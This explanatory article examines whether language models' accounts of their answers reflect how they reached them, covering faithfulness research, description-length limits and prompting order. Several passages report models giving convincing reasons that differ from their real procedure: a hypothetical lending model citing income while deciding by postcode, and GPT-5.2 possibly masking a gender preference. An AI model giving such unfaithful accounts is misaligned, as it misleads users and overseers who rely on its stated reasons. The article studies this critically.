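# Output-consistent and process-consistent explanations: whether a language model's account of its answer reflects how it got there

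## What it means for an explanation to fit an answer or to fit the procedure

A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. It is *output-consistent* when the answer would follow from it, whether or not the model reached the answer that way. It is *process-consistent* when it matches the procedure that produced the answer, in which case it also holds for related inputs. Output consistency needs only a reason that leads to the answer, while process consistency is possible only if the model has a stable procedure, the procedure can be described at a usable length, and the model can produce that description.

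The idea of process consistency goes back to a 2023 study of OpenAI's model GPT-4 by Bubeck and colleagues. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) reprints a dialogue from that study in which process consistency is missing. Asked to translate "The doctor is here" into Portuguese, which has a masculine and a feminine word for doctor, GPT-4 wrote "O médico está aqui", with the masculine noun. When the user asked why, it answered that the English sentence doesn't specify gender and that Portuguese usually defaults to the masculine form. The user then asked for professions whose default form is feminine, and GPT-4 listed nurse, teacher, secretary and actress, with *professora* for teacher. In a new session, however, it translated "The teacher is here" as "O professor está aqui", with the masculine noun, and again gave the masculine default as its reason.

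Each explanation fits its own translation, but the explanations and the list cannot all describe the same rule. If GPT-4 gave every profession its default gender, and the default for teacher is feminine, the second translation should have been "A professora está aqui".

It is less clear what went wrong. The two translations alone are compatible with a simple rule of using the masculine whenever the English leaves the gender open. If GPT-4 followed that rule, both explanations were right and the list was wrong. But GPT-4 may have chosen the gender in some other way, such as by how often each form occurs with similar sentences in its training text, with the masculine-default explanation fitting both translations by coincidence. The dialogue does not provide enough evidence to tell which happened. A translation of "The nurse is here" would have helped, because a feminine *enfermeira* would count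 against the masculine-default rule.

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) had already described this difficulty in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*. In their example, a model answers two questions about the same picture. It answers that there is an animal, because there is a dog in the image, and that there is no husky, because there is no dog in the image. The contradiction shows that either at least one explanation misdescribes how the model decided or the model decided badly at least once, but it doesn't show which. The model may have detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other, in which case both explanations are accurate. The GPT-4 dialogue is also limited because, as Liao and Vaughan point out, it came from an early version of the model and the outputs may not replicate. It illustrates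 a kind of failure, but we can't infer from it how common the failure is, least of all in the much stronger models of 2026.

### Where the explanation comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software picks one. The model explains an answer in the same way, by continuing a text that now includes the question, the answer and the user's "why?". Liao and Vaughan observe that training teaches models to generate plausible text without grounding it in facts, including when the text is about the models themselves.

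*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) draws the strong conclusion in its title from the same facts. The model produces the explanation in a new run, and if information about how the earlier output came about is not accessible in that run, the explanation cannot reflect it. The conclusion depends on that condition, and whether it holds for a particular model is an empirical question. An explanation can also match the procedure without any access to it, since a guess can be correct.

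Models also write reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is part of the text from which the model computes its answer, so it can influence the answer, while an explanation added afterwards cannot. But the reasoning may not include everything that influenced the answer. Liao and Vaughan cite a study in which biased prompts heavily swayed models' answers while the written reasoning systematically omitted the bias. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) adds that asking for an explanation, whether before or after the answer, can change the decision, so the model may have answered differently if it had not been asked to explain.

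### Convincing, correct and faithful

Research on explanations describes much of this with the terms plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the definitions that most later work uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Neither guarantees the other. The paper gives the example of a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then attaches similar ones to a model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right to people because it learned to imitate human ones, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's reasoning.

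They conclude that measurements of faithfulness should not involve human judgments of quality. A person who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject usefulness as a measure, using a hypothetical example. Suppose a system highlights the words that supposedly drove each decision, but it picks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresents the model's reasons.

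Output consistency differs from plausibility, because an answer can follow from an explanation that a reader finds unconvincing. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) measured something very close to output consistency in GPT-3 and other models of that time by checking whether each explanation entailed the prediction. With the right prompt structure, more than 80 percent of explanations did so on all three datasets. Fewer were factual, meaning true to the text they were supposed to be based on. So a model's answer can follow from an explanation that misstates the text.

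An explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues stress. If a model decides by a bad rule and reports that rule, its explanation is faithful. Such an explanation is often the most useful kind, because it shows what to fix.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates a complicated process and loses information, so a determined critic will nearly always find an input on which it fails. They propose judging how faithful an explanation is for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of input. Process consistency should also be treated as a matter of degree, since an account of how a model translates professions can hold for most of them and fail for a few.

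### Two senses of "procedure"

The definitions leave open what a "reasoning process" or a "procedure" is. For example, someone might compute 23 × 11 and get 253. They may have used long multiplication, adding 23 × 1 = 23 and 23 × 10 = 230. Or they may have used a shortcut, adding the digits of 23 and putting the sum, 5, between the 2 and the 3. Either method explains the answer, but the answer alone doesn't show which one they used.

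Testing other inputs can help. The shortcut as just described gives the wrong answer when the digits add up to 10 or more, unless the person carries the extra ten to the left.

| Problem | Long multiplication | Digit sum, no carrying | Digit sum with carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 × 11 | 253 | 253 | 253 |
| 45 × 11 | 495 | 495 | 495 |
| 47 × 11 | 517 | 4117 | 517 |
| 88 × 11 | 968 | 8168 | 968 |

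Long multiplication and the shortcut without carrying give the same answer for only 45 of the 90 two-digit numbers, those whose digits add up to 9 or less. Each number drawn at random has an even chance of exposing the difference, so five draws would miss it about 3 percent of the time. Testing only 23, 34 and 52 would not reveal the difference, because the digits of each add up to 9 or less.

With carrying, the shortcut is correct for every two-digit number. If the digits are *a* and *b*, then

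11 × (10*a* + *b*) = 100*a* + 10(*a* + *b*) + *b*,

which puts *a* in the hundreds place, the digit sum in the tens place and *b* in the units place. It now agrees with long multiplication on all 90 numbers, and no list of answers, however long, can tell the two apart. They still differ in their steps. Long multiplication goes through the intermediate result 230, and the shortcut never forms that number. (Both add 2 and 3 at some point, so a description of the steps has to be fairly detailed before the difference shows.)

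"Procedure" therefore has two senses. The *decision rule* is the pattern by which answers depend on inputs, whatever computation implements it. The *internal computation* is the series of steps that implements the rule. In a language model, these steps take place in the activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to an output. Long multiplication and the shortcut with carrying implement the same decision rule through different computations. A student who used that shortcut but reports having done long multiplication is right about the rule and wrong about the steps. A student who used the shortcut without carrying and makes the same report is wrong about both, even though 253 is the correct answer.

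To state the decision-rule sense more formally, let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer to input *x*, and *g*(*x*) the answer one would get by applying its explanation as a rule. The explanation is output-consistent for the original input *x*₀ if *g*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₀). Process consistency also requires *g* and *f* to agree on the inputs related to *x*₀. Because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, *f*(*x*) is then a distribution over answers, and a single mismatch is weak evidence that the explanation is inconsistent.

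*Self-CTRL* (2026), which describes a training method, uses the decision-rule sense. The method prompts a model to describe how it handles a type of request, such as one involving discrimination, and separately gives it a request of that type. The model is self-consistent if the description predicts or explains its behavior with high probability, a definition that doesn't refer to activations.

Research on faithfulness has often treated the two senses as one. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests researchers were using. One, which they call the model assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The multiplication example contradicts this if "reasoning process" means the computation. Under the assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same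 decisions. If two students always give the same answers, a method that correctly reports long multiplication for one and the shortcut for the other would fail this test. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to make the assumptions explicit and left their merits for later discussion. Measuring faithfulness is still a problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, says that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and so rely on proxies, whose results can vary with the task and the model.

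Whether two rules are the same can depend on which inputs count as related, and that is not always obvious. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, discusses Clever Hans, a horse who tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. "Hans does arithmetic" and "Hans reacts to the person asking" predict the same taps as long as the questioner knows the answer. New inputs were enough to show which rule he followed. Investigators tested him with blinders, without the crowd and with different questioners, and found that he did well only when the questioner knew the answer.

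Grzankowski also imagines two models that make mortgage decisions, neither of which approves any Hispanic American applicant. One model represents the applicants' ethnicity and uses it. The other responds to an odd and financially irrelevant property that, by coincidence, belongs to exactly the same people. The two models make the same decision on every real applicant. A tester could tell them apart with an invented applicant who had the odd property but a different ethnicity. However, the tester would need to know which property to vary, and finding that out may require looking inside the model.

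### Quine's schoolboys and the stocking study

Philosophers and psychologists drew versions of this distinction long before language models existed. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, separates behavior that *fits* a rule from behavior that a rule *guides*. He imagines two grammars of English, one old-fashioned and one streamlined, that allow the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys because both describe it correctly, but each guides only the half who learned from it, since guidance is a matter of cause and effect.

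Quine was criticizing the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers follow particular rules without being able to state them. Quine asked what evidence could show that a speaker tacitly follows one grammar when another allows the same sentences. Judgments about which sentences are well formed cannot settle this, since the grammars agree on all of them. He thought other behavior might, such as a readiness to accept certain transformations or inferences and not others. He doubted that simply asking speakers would help. Suppose one grammar builds the sentence ABC from AB and C, and the other builds it from A and BC. The linguist has no test yet for which parts are the real ones, and a speaker's answer does not supply one. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general view that Chomsky answered these criticisms adequately, but disagrees with it.

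Like long multiplication and the shortcut with carrying, the two grammars give the same results in different ways. Quine's notion of guidance is stricter than process consistency, though, because he counts a rule as guiding someone only if that person knows it and can state it. A language model's internal computation is like Chomsky's tacit grammar in that it causes the outputs, but the model may not be able to describe it. Researchers who have a model's weights have an advantage over Quine's linguist because they can record and change the model's activations. Relying only on the model's stated reasons, without examining its activations, is what Quine warned about.

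*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) examines what people do when asked for their reasons. In one study, presented as a consumer survey in a shop, researchers asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality, and then why. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer raised the possibility. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people in this situation judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than recalling how they made it. A stocking's knit or sheerness seems a plausible cause, but its position on the table does not.

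This theory predicts that people will sometimes be right about their reasons only because their common-sense theory happens to be right. The article reports an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this. Women read a job applicant's file and rated her on four qualities. The researchers had varied five facts, including whether the file described her as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview, so they could measure how much each fact affected the ratings. The readers then reported how much each fact had influenced them, and other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence a reader. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For how much they liked the applicant, the readers' reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders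 did no better or worse. The readers seem to have used the same common-sense theory as everybody else, which predicted the effects on intelligence ratings well but not the effects on liking. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter test, in which a report counts as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess could have been.

They acknowledged that some people in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the experiments do not show that people could never report accurately. The interpretation is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who think the stocking study discredits introspection misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about.

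A language model could produce reasons in the way the study describes, whether or not people do. Its training text is full of common-sense theories about why people make the choices they do, and it can draw on these without using any information about its own computation. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) warns that a system that predicts human decisions well and then gives a persuasive account of them can look just like one that explains them. The same warning applies to a model's accounts of its own answers.

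### What depends on the difference

One reason to want an explanation is to predict what the model will do next. For this purpose, the model's decision rule matters much more than the steps behind it. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, give the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, and then says penguins cannot. The explanation fits the answer about sparrows, but someone who relied on it would expect the model to say that penguins can fly. Still, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations help other models predict what the explaining model will do.

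An engineer debugging a model needs to know what causes its behavior, because an explanation that only fits the model's answers may lead them to change the wrong part. In the mortgage example, both models need to be shut down, but an engineer repairing them would have to remove a representation of ethnicity from one and a spurious pattern from the other. Liao and Vaughan suggest that debugging or adapting a model may require a more faithful explanation than an ordinary user needs in a low-stakes application. A user who asks why a chatbot recommended a recipe, for example, often needs only a good reason to cook it.

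An output-consistent explanation can do the most damage when it leads people to misplace their trust. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will offend again, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge then acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction. Liao and Vaughan cite evidence that merely providing an explanation can raise trust in a model, even when the explanation is meaningless. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which readers found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong, which can make the errors harder to notice. They would still let people use such explanations as arguments to weigh on their merits. For example, a doctor can check whether the symptoms a model lists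 support a diagnosis without knowing whether those symptoms led the model to it.

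## Three conditions under which the two coincide

A model can give an explanation that fits both its answer and its procedure if three conditions hold. *Simulability* means that the model uses a procedure for the task that stays the same across related inputs and wordings. The *existence of a faithful process explanation* means that some statement of usable length accurately describes that procedure. *Approximability* means that the model can itself produce that statement, or something close to it. If any condition fails, the model can still write an explanation that fits its answer.

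### Simulability

Suppose a teacher asks a model to compare two essays. The model chooses the essay with the stronger argument when asked "Which essay is better?", but whichever essay comes first when asked "Which essay would you pick?" Suppose also that it can describe either method in one sentence. Asked the first question, it chooses an essay and explains that the argument is stronger. This explanation fits the answer and correctly describes how the model reached it. But a teacher who relied on it would be surprised when the second question brought a different answer.

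A quick sign of this failure is that the answer changes when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. A tester should also repeat the original wording a few times, since answers can vary between runs. Stable answers are weaker evidence than unstable ones, because different tendencies can produce the same answer. If the better essay also comes first, for example, the model's tendency to pick the better essay and its tendency to pick the first one both lead to the same choice.

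Liao and Vaughan expect trouble here because language models can respond inconsistently to prompts of the same type, and their behavior can change after an update that the provider barely documents. They also say it is unclear how far findings about one task carry over to another. If a model uses different internal processes for different tasks, each task may need its own explanation.

Whether a procedure counts as stable depends partly on how we describe the inputs. A model's weights don't change between updates, so in a strict sense it applies the same function every time. The essay model follows one rule, which is to go by the argument if the question says "better" and by position if it says "pick". That rule is still short enough to use. If a hundred wordings each triggered a different habit, the full rule would need a hundred clauses, and its length would be the problem. A random procedure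 can also be stable. If a model always picks an essay by the equivalent of a coin flip, "I picked at random" describes its procedure correctly.

Simulability is a property of a model on a given task and doesn't depend on any explanation. It is easy to confuse with *simulatability*, which is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's other answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much reading the explanation improves an observer's accuracy, then divides that gain by the gain that perfect prediction would give. A perfectly stable model can therefore score zero if its explanations don't help the observer predict its answers.

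Low simulability also limits the score. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and gives its usual answer on 90 percent of runs. No observer can then predict more than 90 percent of its answers on average. If the observer already gets 80 percent right without an explanation, an explanation can add at most 10 of the 20 points that perfect prediction would add, so the score cannot exceed 0.5.

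### A faithful account of usable length

A model can also give perfectly stable answers without having a procedure that anyone could describe briefly. Suppose someone is inventing a language with two genders and asks a model to assign one to each of 1,000 nouns. The model assigns them arbitrarily, but its choices stay the same however the question is worded, and it can report its choice for any noun. Asked why "bridge" is feminine, it writes that bridges connect people and that things which connect are feminine in this language. That explanation fits the answer for "bridge", but "rope" is masculine even though ropes also connect things, and no other short rule would predict the 1,000 genders much better.

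The quick sign is that each time the model amends its rule to cover the exceptions, the new rule fails on about half of the next batch of nouns.

An exact account that works for any list of choices needs 1,000 bits, one for each noun. With two options for each noun, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists. A statement of *k* bits (*k* zeros or ones) can take only 2*ᵏ* forms, so it can single out at most 2*ᵏ* lists.

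An account that may contain errors can be shorter. Let *e* be the share of nouns it may get wrong. The minimum length for *n* nouns is then about

*n*(1 − *H*(*e*)), where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

*H* is the binary entropy, the number of bits per noun needed to identify the exceptions. For *e* = 0.1 it is 0.469, so identifying 100 exceptions among 1,000 nouns takes up to 469 bits. Adding this list to the flawed account would make it exact. An exact account takes 1,000 bits, so the flawed account must contain at least 531.

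| Share of nouns the account may get wrong | Bits to identify the exceptions | Bits the account needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 3% | 194 | 806 |
| 10% | 469 | 531 |
| 20% | 722 | 278 |
| 30% | 881 | 119 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 0 |

The last row gives the result of guessing by coin flip, with no account. A few lists are easier to describe than the formula implies, but an account 20 bits shorter than the table gives could cover only about one list in a million. The figures are also on the low side, because they assume the most efficient code possible. The obvious way to get 10 percent errors is to state the gender of 800 nouns and guess the other 200, which takes 800 bits.

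Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, use an average of 4.6 characters per English word and 7 bits per character of basic text. At that rate, a 20-word sentence could hold about 640 bits, not counting spaces, which seems to be enough for an account with 10 percent errors. But most strings of characters are not words. If the writer may use any 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, in any order, the limit falls to 266 bits, which is too few even for an account with 20 percent errors. Real sentences also have to be grammatical and make sense. A common estimate for English is about one bit per letter, or roughly 90 bits for the sentence, which would at best reduce the errors from 50 percent to about 32 percent.

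The one way around these limits is to refer to something the reader already has. For someone who owns a French dictionary, "Use the gender of the French word" can settle 1,000 choices in seven words, because the dictionary contains the rest of the information. So whether an account of usable length exists depends on the audience as well as on the model.

### How regularity shortens an account

The noun example is a worst case because the choices have no pattern. Suppose instead that a model assigns genders to 1,000 Portuguese nouns by making those that end in *-a* feminine and the rest masculine, with 30 exceptions. This rule fits in one sentence and is right for 97 percent of the nouns. If the choices were arbitrary, describing them with the same accuracy would take 806 bits.

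An exact account would have to include the exceptions. If they are scattered at random, identifying them takes about 190 bits, more than the rule takes. But if they are the nouns of Greek origin that end in *-ma*, such as *problema* and *sistema*, one extra clause covers them all.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, equate structure with compressibility. A pendulum's motion has structure because an equation and a starting position can reproduce a long series of observations. They add that compression alone does not give understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to understand. An account must therefore be short when stated in terms its reader can follow.

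Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism conjectures that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalize. If so, a faithful account should exist wherever a model has learned a general method. The reasoning is plausible, because a model can handle new cases only by exploiting some regularity. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that models sometimes memorize answers or rely on faulty heuristics, and a regularity that a network can use may still be awkward to put into words.

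A model's size doesn't set a minimum length for a description of its decision rule. Suzuki and Wang point out that a model's weights and code are together a completely faithful description of it, but that nobody could read them. Even compressed, the 7 billion weights of a small model take up 28 billion bits, which would take about seven years to read without a break. The weights show how much space the network has for its internal computation, and a description of that computation may well be long. But a network of that size could have learned a decision rule as simple as "masculine unless the noun ends in *-a*".

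### Rudin's argument and the formal limits

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument against short explanations of complicated models. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model, and we could use it and discard the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. Even 90 percent agreement is a poor basis for trust, because one explanation in ten is wrong and the user doesn't know which. Rudin recommends using models that are simple enough to read instead.

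This argument works only if "equal" means equal as a decision rule, giving the same output for every input. A short rule can match an enormous network in this sense and still be a false account of its steps. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) states the argument more precisely using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. If an explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a fixed constant, the two must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the program for the explanation would also compute the model's function, so the model's complexity could not be that much higher.

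This supports Rudin, but less strongly than it may seem. The comparison is with the shortest program that gives the same answers, which may be far shorter than the model, and nobody can compute its length in general. The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on an input that no user will ever enter. For arbitrary choices, the counting argument is more informative because it also shows how many errors remain at a given length.

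Rudin also considers a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions while naming a factor that the model never uses. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

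Rudin presents an alternative to COMPAS that uses three rules about age and past crimes and predicts new arrests equally well. That is a reason to use the rules, but it doesn't make them an explanation of COMPAS, since two models can be right equally often and still disagree about many individuals.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measured performance as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An opaque model scored 0.917, an interpretable model that adds up one curve for each input scored 0.900, and a predictor built only from explanations of the opaque model scored 0.895. The explanations thus conveyed nearly as much about the task as the interpretable model did, which counts somewhat against Rudin's advice. But these scores measure how well each predictor does the task. An explanation can help predict who will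 fall ill, for example, and still misdescribe how the model decides.

Suzuki and Wang prove a limit that also applies to systems with long outputs, such as text and images. Let *x* be an input, *y* the right output, and *Q*(*y*|*x*) the probability that the model gives it. Apart from small terms,

−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + (length of the account in bits) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*),

where *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. Someone with a complete account of the model's probabilities can reconstruct *y* from a code of −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) bits. The account and the code together therefore describe *y*, and they cannot be shorter than its shortest description. If the right outputs are complex and the model is good at producing them, the first term is small and the account has to be long.

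Applying this to the invented language gives the same result as before. If *x* is the whole list of 1,000 nouns and *y* is an arbitrary list of genders that the model reproduces perfectly, the account needs about 1,000 bits. If *x* is a single noun, *y* is one bit, and the inequality sets almost no minimum length for the account. The theorem therefore seriously limits complete accounts of how a model writes essays but barely limits accounts of a single yes-or-no decision. It also covers only completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful ones to future work and recommend explaining the parts of a model's behavior that matter for the application.

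### Approximability

A model may be unable to write a short, accurate account even when one exists. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to label strings of five words according to simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". For ten of these rules, GPT-3 labeled more than 90 percent of test strings correctly, including strings altered to cause errors. But when asked to write down the rule, it failed in all 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten.

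A wrong rule can fit the answer in such a task. For the string "lizard rain ox snow paris", the rules "contains the word 'lizard'" and "starts with the word 'lizard'" both give the label "true". They give different labels only when "lizard" appears in the string but not at the start.

Approximability appears to be the only condition that fails here, though simulability is in some doubt. Sherburn and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 without one type of alteration and then tested them on that type. When they left out strings with added formatting marks, accuracy on such strings passed 90 percent for only three of the ten rules, so GPT-3 may have learned something narrower than the intended rule. The result is also specific to an old model. When the task was given through examples in the prompt, GPT-4 already stated the rule correctly 72 percent of the time on the three rules it applied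 best.

A quick way to check for this failure is to show the model's answers, without its explanation, to a person or another model and ask for a rule that predicts them. If that rule is as short as the model's explanation and predicts new answers more accurately, a better explanation exists and the model did not give it. If nobody can find such a rule, the problem is more likely that none exists.

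### Which inputs count as related

Each condition can hold for one set of inputs and fail for a larger one. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) make this precise for *sufficient reasons*. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values guarantee the answer, whatever values the other features take. Their example is a program that labels images as "0" or "1". A few pixels may guarantee the label "0" among all images of those two digits. But if the remaining pixels can also show part of a cat, the same few pixels may no longer guarantee that label.

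They therefore define sufficiency relative to a context *C*, the set of inputs that matter. The features in *S* are a sufficient reason for the answer to *x* if every input in *C* that agrees with *x* on *S* gets the same answer. Restricting the context can make a short reason correct, but it can also make reasons harder to find. For a decision tree, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped if *C* includes every possible image. Amir and colleagues prove that the task becomes NP-hard when *C* includes only realistic images, which means no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Part of the difficulty is deciding which images are realistic.

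*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) uses a definition of sufficiency that allows exceptions. A reason is sufficient to degree δ if the answer stays the same with probability at least δ when the other features vary according to some distribution. The same reason can therefore be sufficient to degree 0.95 for one population of inputs and fall well short of that for another.

Li (2026) proves in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that if an explanation is systematically wrong on a group of inputs, a modest shift toward that group is enough to expose it. The Portuguese rule without its extra clause is wrong for 3 percent of nouns, those of Greek origin ending in *-ma*, which are common in medical texts. If a fifth of a text's nouns came from that group and the rest were typical of the original list, the rule would be wrong for about 22 percent of the text's nouns, even though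 neither the model nor the explanation had changed.

Average accuracy can be misleading even without a shift, because readers apply an explanation to inputs that share the features it cites. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares methods that explain a prediction by fitting a simple formula to the model's behavior on similar inputs. It found that a formula can be accurate on average over those inputs but wrong on the ones with the features it cites. A user who reads that an applicant was refused because of a short credit history will apply that explanation to other people with short credit histories, so it has to be accurate for them.

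At the other extreme, the set of inputs may contain only the original one. Researchers who study a model's internal computation often look for a circuit, a small part of the network that performs a given task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit can match the full model on one input while computing a very different function. Any output-consistent explanation passes when the set has a single input, so process consistency requires a larger set. The set should include the inputs for which people will use the explanation, and anyone who reports that an explanation is accurate should say for which inputs.

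### Whether the conditions are necessary and sufficient

Process consistency, as defined here, requires simulability. If a model's answers to a set of inputs follow no stable pattern, not even a stable set of probabilities, no account can hold across that set. But a report of a single answer can be accurate without simulability. The model that contradicted itself about the dog may have described both of its decisions correctly. Someone investigating one bad decision may need only an accurate report of that decision.

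A usable account must exist, almost by definition, since a model cannot give an account that doesn't exist. But "usable" and "accurate" can be interpreted more or less strictly. When no short account covers all 1,000 nouns, one may still cover the 50 that a user cares about. Rao shows that an account of a limited region of a function can be much simpler than an account of the whole function.

Approximability is necessary only if the explanation has to come from the model, since a researcher may find and state the rule when the model cannot. A model can also state the right rule once by luck, so one accurate explanation is weak evidence that it can reliably produce others.

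The three conditions are not jointly sufficient, because a model that can explain itself accurately may still write something else. For example, a lending model might decide every application by postcode. The rule is stable and fits in a sentence, and the model states it when an engineer asks. When a rejected applicant asks, the model writes about income and savings, because those are the usual reasons in rejection letters. All three conditions hold, but the applicant still gets an explanation that fits the decision and not how the model reached it.

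Developers often train models using human preferences as a reward. People comparing two explanations can see which one reads better, but usually can't tell which one matches the model's procedure. If they prefer a respectable reason to an accurate one, training will favor the respectable reason. Liao and Vaughan found that when they asked ChatGPT why it had produced an output, it often gave a justification that had little to do with its internal process, such as the purpose its recommendation served.

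*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports a possible case of this kind. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When they swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. A preference for sparing women would explain both choices. That preference is easy to state, but many readers would object to it. Two answers are not enough to establish that the models followed this rule, and even if they did, they may have been unable to report it.

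The researchers conclude from the study's broader results that models mostly have difficulty putting into words how they use the most relevant facts, which would be a failure of approximability. The results suggest that hiding an unwelcome reason is less common. In a task about predicting people's income, changing the person's education made an explanation about 1.4 times as likely to lead all of the predictor models to the wrong answer, and changing the occupation made it about 1.25 times as likely. Changing sex, race or age made almost no difference.

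One way to tell the two problems apart is to vary who asks and what the answer will be used for. If the accurate account appears under some prompts, the model can give it but doesn't always do so. If it never appears, the model may be unable to give it, or the tester may not have found the right prompt.

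## Getting an explanation and checking that it fits the answer

A model can explain the same answer differently depending on when and how someone asks. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

### Before or after the answer

Let *x* be the input, *y* the answer and *z* the explanation. In the notation of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a model that answers first draws *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*) and then *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*). A model that explains first draws *z* from *p*(*z* | *x*) and then *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). A model that answers first can tailor its explanation to the answer, while one that explains first may give an answer that doesn't follow from its explanation.

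In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett compared the two orders on four models available in 2022. In one task, the models answered questions such as "Who hangs out with a student?" about a short text, and a program checked whether each explanation entailed the answer.

| Model | Fits the answer, explained first | Fits the answer, explained afterwards |
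|---|---|---|
| OPT | 47.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3 | 64.8% | 83.2% |
| InstructGPT | 64.8% | 95.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | 85.2% | 96.4% |

Explanations fit the answer more often when they came after it, but they were not more truthful. Of the explanations InstructGPT wrote after answering, 51.6 percent were true to the text, compared with 72.8 percent of those it wrote before answering. On another task, where it explained first, InstructGPT had to say whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older. It correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, but then wrongly answered Atzerodt.

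The order also changed how often the models were right. On the first task, text-davinci-002 scored 72.0 percent without explanations, 81.1 percent when it explained afterwards and 86.9 percent when it explained first. Explaining afterwards could help because the prompt contained worked examples with explanations, which the model processed before it answered. But when the task was to determine whether one sentence followed from another, explaining first cut InstructGPT's score from 56.8 to 41.8 percent.

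More recent models can also change their answers when asked for reasons. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between gambles and give either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. Asking for an explanation shifted the choices of conversational models considerably, but hardly changed those of more than half of the models trained for reasoning. A one-sentence explanation usually moved choices toward the gamble with the higher expected payoff, and a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back. The experiment did not separate explanations given before the choice from those given after it.

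The safest way to explain an answer that a model gives in ordinary use is to get the answer first, with a prompt that doesn't mention explanations, and then ask why.

### In the same conversation or a fresh one

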